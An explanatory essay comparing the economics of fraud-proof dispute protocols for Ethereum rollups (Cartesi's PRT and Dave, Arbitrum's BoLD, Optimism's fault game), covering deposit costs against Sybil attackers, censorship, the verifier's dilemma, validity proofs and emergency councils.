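The long window guards against *censorship*, in which an attacker keeps an opponent's transactions off Ethereum. The designers assume that nobody can do this for more than a week in total. Even honest users have to wait until the window closes to withdraw their money to Ethereum.

*Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) points out that one honest *validator*, someone who reruns the transactions, is enough to keep a proposer honest. Obfuscated arguments are no threat here because the validator can rerun the whole program.

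A liar can post many false claims under different names, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, an essay by a contributor to the rollup project Cartesi, notes that the liar can make up results without running the program. The honest side has to run the program and then deal with every false claim.

### The price of many false claims

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) lists three costs of taking part in a dispute: transaction fees, computing, and deposits. The winner gets its deposit back, and the losers' deposits can cover its fees. But the honest side needs the money while the dispute is running. If it runs out of money, it can no longer reply, and a false claim wins.

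Suppose each claim needs a deposit of 1 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. A match between two claims costs the honest side 0.05 ETH in fees and can last a week. For refereed delegation, Canetti and colleagues proposed that the honest side meet its opponents either one after another or all at once. Either way, it plays *k* matches against *k* false claims. In a knockout tournament, the false claims also eliminate one another, so the honest side plays only about log₂(*k* + 1) matches. The table gives the honest side's fees and the delay.

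| False claims | Attacker's deposits | One after another | All at once | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ETH | 0.05 ETH, 1 week | 0.05 ETH, 1 week | 0.05 ETH, 1 week |
| 15 | 15 ETH | 0.75 ETH, 15 weeks | 0.75 ETH, 1 week | 0.2 ETH, 4 weeks |
| 1,023 | 1,023 ETH | 51 ETH, 20 years | 51 ETH, 1 week | 0.5 ETH, 10 weeks |
| 1,048,575 | about 1 million ETH | 52,000 ETH, 20,000 years | 52,000 ETH, 1 week | 1 ETH, 20 weeks |

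The honest side deposits 1 ETH in every case. If matches run one after another, an attacker with about a thousand ETH can block withdrawals for twenty years. If all the matches run at once, the dispute ends in a week. However, the honest side then needs enough computers for every match, and its fees grow in proportion to the attacker's deposits. A tournament keeps the fees tiny but takes longer.

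### Tournaments that a liar cannot throw

A simple knockout tournament fails because a liar can post the true result and then lose a match on purpose. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) prevents this by making every participant commit to a fingerprint of the computation's whole record instead of only its result. Each later move has to fit the fingerprint, so nobody who has committed to the true record can misrepresent it. The contract can then treat everyone with the same fingerprint as one team and let any member play for it.

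Fingerprinting the machine's memory after every step would take too long, so in their larger experiment Nehab and Teixeira did it only about once every 17 million steps. They settled disagreements within such a stretch through further tournaments with more closely spaced fingerprints. The program calculated electricity bills for 100 households in about ten billion steps, and one honest participant defeated 300 dishonest ones. On one processor core, the program took 109 seconds alone and 250 seconds with the fingerprints, so an honest participant needed a little more than twice the computing time. The tournament lasted 128 minutes, but an ordinary server acted as referee, so the test involved no Ethereum fees or censorship.

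On Ethereum, every match in this protocol, PRT, has to allow for a week of censorship. Dave, its successor at Cartesi, allows for one week in total across the whole dispute. With the recommended settings, Dave sorts the claims into groups of four, and each claim plays the other three in a round of 18 hours. A claim that doesn't win its group gets a mark against it. An attacker can make a properly defended claim lose a round only by censoring its defenders for at least eight hours. Twenty-one such losses would use up the whole week, so Dave eliminates a claim at its twenty-first mark.

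Nehab and colleagues calculate that the honest side needs 10 ETH to defend against a million false claims, each with a deposit of 3 ETH. This covers one deposit and about 7 ETH in fees. The dispute would last about five weeks. They proved that the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of claims, but the five-week estimate is based on the most effective delaying strategy that a computer search found in smaller disputes.

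### Buying speed with large deposits

Arbitrum prioritized speed in its dispute protocol, BoLD. The true claim competes with all the false ones at once, and a claim wins when it has spent a total of seven days without an unanswered challenge. Withdrawals therefore take at most 14 days, even if a dispute starts at the last moment.

Like PRT, BoLD narrows a dispute in several levels, and each level requires a new deposit. On Arbitrum One, the deposits are 3,600 ETH for the original claim, 555 ETH at the next level and 79 ETH at the last. An attacker who posts a hundred false claims deposits 360,000 ETH and can force the honest side to deposit 55,500 ETH at the next level, where the attacker doesn't have to deposit anything. The attacker deposits about 6.5 times as much as the honest side. With fees included, Arbitrum gives a ratio of 6.46, so defeating a billion-dollar attack would take about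 $155 million. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives a ratio of ten to one, which doesn't match these deposits.

A better ratio would require much larger deposits, because each level's deposit has to exceed the next one's by the same factor. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* gives an example where a challenge costs $1,000 in fees and computing. A tenfold advantage for the honest side then requires a top deposit of $1 million, and a hundredfold advantage requires $1 billion. Arbitrum lets people pool money for a deposit, so no single honest validator has to own 3,600 ETH, but the contributors together still need enough to match the attack.

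With only one level, the honest side does much better. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, derives the cost for such a version of BoLD, which he helped to design. If an attacker has a budget *T* and each claim needs a deposit *B*, the attacker can post *T*/*B* false claims. The honest side pays fees *P* to refute each one and also makes one deposit of its own:

*C* = (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*

If an attacker has *T* = 3 million ETH, each refutation costs *P* = 1.3 ETH in fees, and the deposit *B* is 100 ETH, the honest side needs about 39,100 ETH, nearly all of it for fees. If the deposit is 100,000 ETH, the fees are trivial, but the honest side needs just over 100,000 ETH, nearly all of it for its own deposit. The honest side needs the least when *B* = √(*TP*), or about 2,000 ETH, which brings its total to about 4,000 ETH. This minimum is 2√(*TP*) in general, so if the attacker has a hundred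 times as much money, the honest side needs only ten times as much.

### Optimism's game of counterclaims

In Optimism's dispute game, anyone may counter any claim, and others may counter the counterclaim. A claim fails if at least one counterclaim against it stands at the end. Every move requires a deposit, which grows as the dispute narrows. Base is another rollup that uses Optimism's software. Under the formula in its *Bond Incentives*, the deposit starts at 0.08 ETH and reaches about 60 ETH at the maximum depth of 73.

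The honest side must also answer some moves that cannot affect the result. A liar can post a false claim and then attack it himself with a badly aimed move. If nobody counters that move, he gets his deposit back. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game* therefore requires honest challengers to counter every such "freeloader" claim.

Nehab and colleagues estimate that the honest side needs at least 51 per cent of what the attacker is willing to lose. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* concludes that the honest side has no relevant advantage and that no choice of deposits would give it one. Both assessments come from people who work on a competing system. Donno's talk comparing the three projects, *Fraud proofs war* (2024), also describes how an attacker may win by outlasting the defenders. This weakens the assumption that a single honest challenger is enough.

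The next table compares the protocols under an attack with 3 million ETH. The amounts come from Nehab and colleagues, except the one for Optimism, which is calculated from their percentage.

| Protocol | How the honest side's funds grow with the attacker's budget *T* | Funds needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | about 51% of *T* | 1.5 million ETH | does not grow with *T* |
| BoLD with three levels | about 15% of *T* | 465,000 ETH | 1 week |
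| BoLD with one level | square root of *T* | 4,000 ETH | 1 week |
| Dave | logarithm of *T* | 10 ETH | 5 weeks |
| PRT with one level | logarithm of *T* | 2 ETH | 22 weeks |

Nehab and colleagues give a figure of 13.4 per cent for three-level BoLD in their text, but their table and Arbitrum's ratio both imply about 15 per cent. Shoup and the Cartesi researchers agree on the growth rates and on the total of 4,000 ETH for one-level BoLD, but disagree about how much delay matters.

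### Paying to cause delay

Under Dave, an attacker who has no hope of winning can still delay everyone else's withdrawals. Shoup calculates that one false claim, backed by a 3 ETH deposit, adds 1.75 days even in a faster version of Dave that its designers propose. If users were trying to withdraw all of the roughly 1 million ETH held in Arbitrum One in April 2025, that delay would cost them about 240 ETH in interest at 5 per cent a year. He argues that the deposit should be at least as large as the harm an attacker can do.

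In answer to a comment, he repeated the calculation with an ordinary week's withdrawals and got about 1.4 ETH, less than Dave's deposit of 3 ETH. For a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH, which has occasionally happened on Arbitrum One, he got 24 ETH. Dave's deposit is therefore large enough for a normal day but far too small for a panic. Arbitrum sized its own deposit for a panic. In October 2024, it estimated that delaying all withdrawals by another week would cost users $3.27 million.

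An attacker can also bribe the people who assemble Ethereum's blocks to leave out the honest side's moves. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) models this for BoLD, where the honest side needs to get at most about 60 transactions into the roughly 50,000 blocks produced in a week. The paper finds that the honest side needs at least $12 million when $10 billion is at stake. This falls to $5.6 million if about 2 per cent of blocks come from people who let default software choose the transactions. The honest side's advantage is much larger here than in the contest over deposits, where it was 6.46 to one.

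### Who checks when nobody cheats

All these calculations assume that an honest validator is watching. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* notes that it is cheaper still for a validator to assume somebody else has checked, especially when cheating seems unlikely. But if every validator assumes this, cheating becomes profitable, a problem researchers call the *verifier's dilemma*.

*opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models under an optimistic protocol, gives a threshold for the chance of cheating, below which a validator who cares only about money never checks. The threshold is *c*/(*R* + *L*), where *c* is the cost of checking one result, *R* is the reward for catching a false one, and *L* is the validator's loss if a false one gets through. If checking an hour's results costs $1 and *R* + *L* is $100,000, such a validator won't check when the proposer cheats less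 than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years.

According to Arbitrum's summary, *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (2023) found that if nobody pays validators to check, people choose their actions at random in the only equilibrium, so some cheating goes unnoticed. Paying validators makes possible an equilibrium in which they check reliably.

*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes two methods that designers have suggested for keeping validators alert. Arbitrum devised "attention challenges", which penalise validators who fail to check. Truebit, an earlier system for outsourced computation, occasionally has participants post wrong results on purpose so that validators have something to find. BoLD pays nothing for checking and doesn't yet use attention challenges, though Arbitrum says a future version might. Base assumes that the deposits won in disputes will cover a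 challenger's other costs, but those rewards depend on somebody cheating.

The dilemma may be milder in practice than in the model. Every Arbitrum node checks claims by default, so anyone who runs one for another reason checks them at no extra cost. People with a lot of money in the rollup also have a reason to check claims, even if nobody pays them.

Proposers have a larger running cost because their 3,600 ETH earns nothing while it is locked up. Arbitrum suggests compensating them at the rate Ethereum validators earn, about 3 to 4 per cent a year, or 108 to 144 ETH. At the exchange rate Shoup used in 2025, $2,000 per ETH, each proposer would receive $216,000 to $288,000 a year, even if there were no disputes.

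### Proving every result

A rollup can avoid both the waiting period and the need for validators to look for fraud by attaching a *validity proof* to every result. This is a computationally sound proof that the contract checks before accepting the result. However, the honest side must produce a proof every time, even when nobody would have lied.

Nehab and colleagues wrote in 2024 that proving a computation that runs comfortably on a laptop would take a supercomputer. Proving a block can still cost little, because each block contains fairly little computation. In April 2025, proving an Ethereum block cost 8.8 cents on average. From this, Shoup estimated that proving one of Arbitrum One's hourly claims would cost about $150, then multiplied that by ten to allow for Arbitrum's heavier programs. With the fee for checking the proof, the total could reach 0.8 ETH an hour, or about $14 million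 a year. Without the factor of ten, it would be about $1.8 million a year. These estimates depend on 2025 prices.

Shoup prefers to produce a proof only when a dispute becomes expensive. One proof of the true claim refutes every false claim, so the honest side never needs more than about 1.8 ETH, however many liars there are. When there are no disputes, the only cost is the interest on a deposit of 0.16 ETH, about $16 a year. The seven-day wait remains because the rollup still has to give people time to object.

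*The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* (Coutinho and Teixeira, 2025) reports that the rollup projects Eclipse, BOB, SOON and MegaETH have adopted a simpler version, in which any dispute leads directly to a proof. As of August 2026, Arbitrum's developers were also working on adding validity proofs to BoLD to cut withdrawal times from seven days to a few hours, according to Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours*. The change was not yet live and still needed a vote by Arbitrum's governing body.

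A flaw in the system that produces these proofs could let a false result through. The proofs' soundness also depends on cryptographic assumptions, some of which came into doubt in late 2026. Shoup suggests keeping a committee that can step in if the proofs fail. But the committee needs time to act, and an attacker may censor it, so a rollup that proves every result would again need the seven-day wait.

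### A short record with people in reserve

Arbitrum announced in December 2022 that its earlier protocol would be vulnerable to delay attacks if anyone could take part. Until BoLD went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025, only approved proposers could post or challenge claims. Anyone can now do so on Arbitrum One.

The costs of large attacks given above are calculated from fees, deposits and assumed budgets, not measured from real attacks. One commenter on Shoup's note complained that the bisection game is "really not happening", apparently meaning that few disputes get that far. Disputes could be rare because deterrence works or because there are few serious attackers.

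An attacker would also have to get past the people who can overrule the protocol. Nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council can together take emergency action, according to Blockworks' *Arbitrum Token Transparency Filing*. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* describes a two-day grace period after a dispute, during which the council can intervene. On rollups that use Optimism's software, the Guardian role can change which type of dispute game counts, according to Optimism's documentation. Optimism also lists a global pause, the power to blacklist individual games, and delayed payment of deposits. Its standard tool sets up new rollups with a game open only to approved participants. Because of these safeguards, even years without a theft would not show that an honest validator can win unaided.

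A long run of wins by honest validators would also be weak evidence about debates over human judgment, because every honest validator gets the same result from a rollup's program. Two people can honestly disagree about a judgment, and under these rules one of them would lose 3,600 ETH without having lied.
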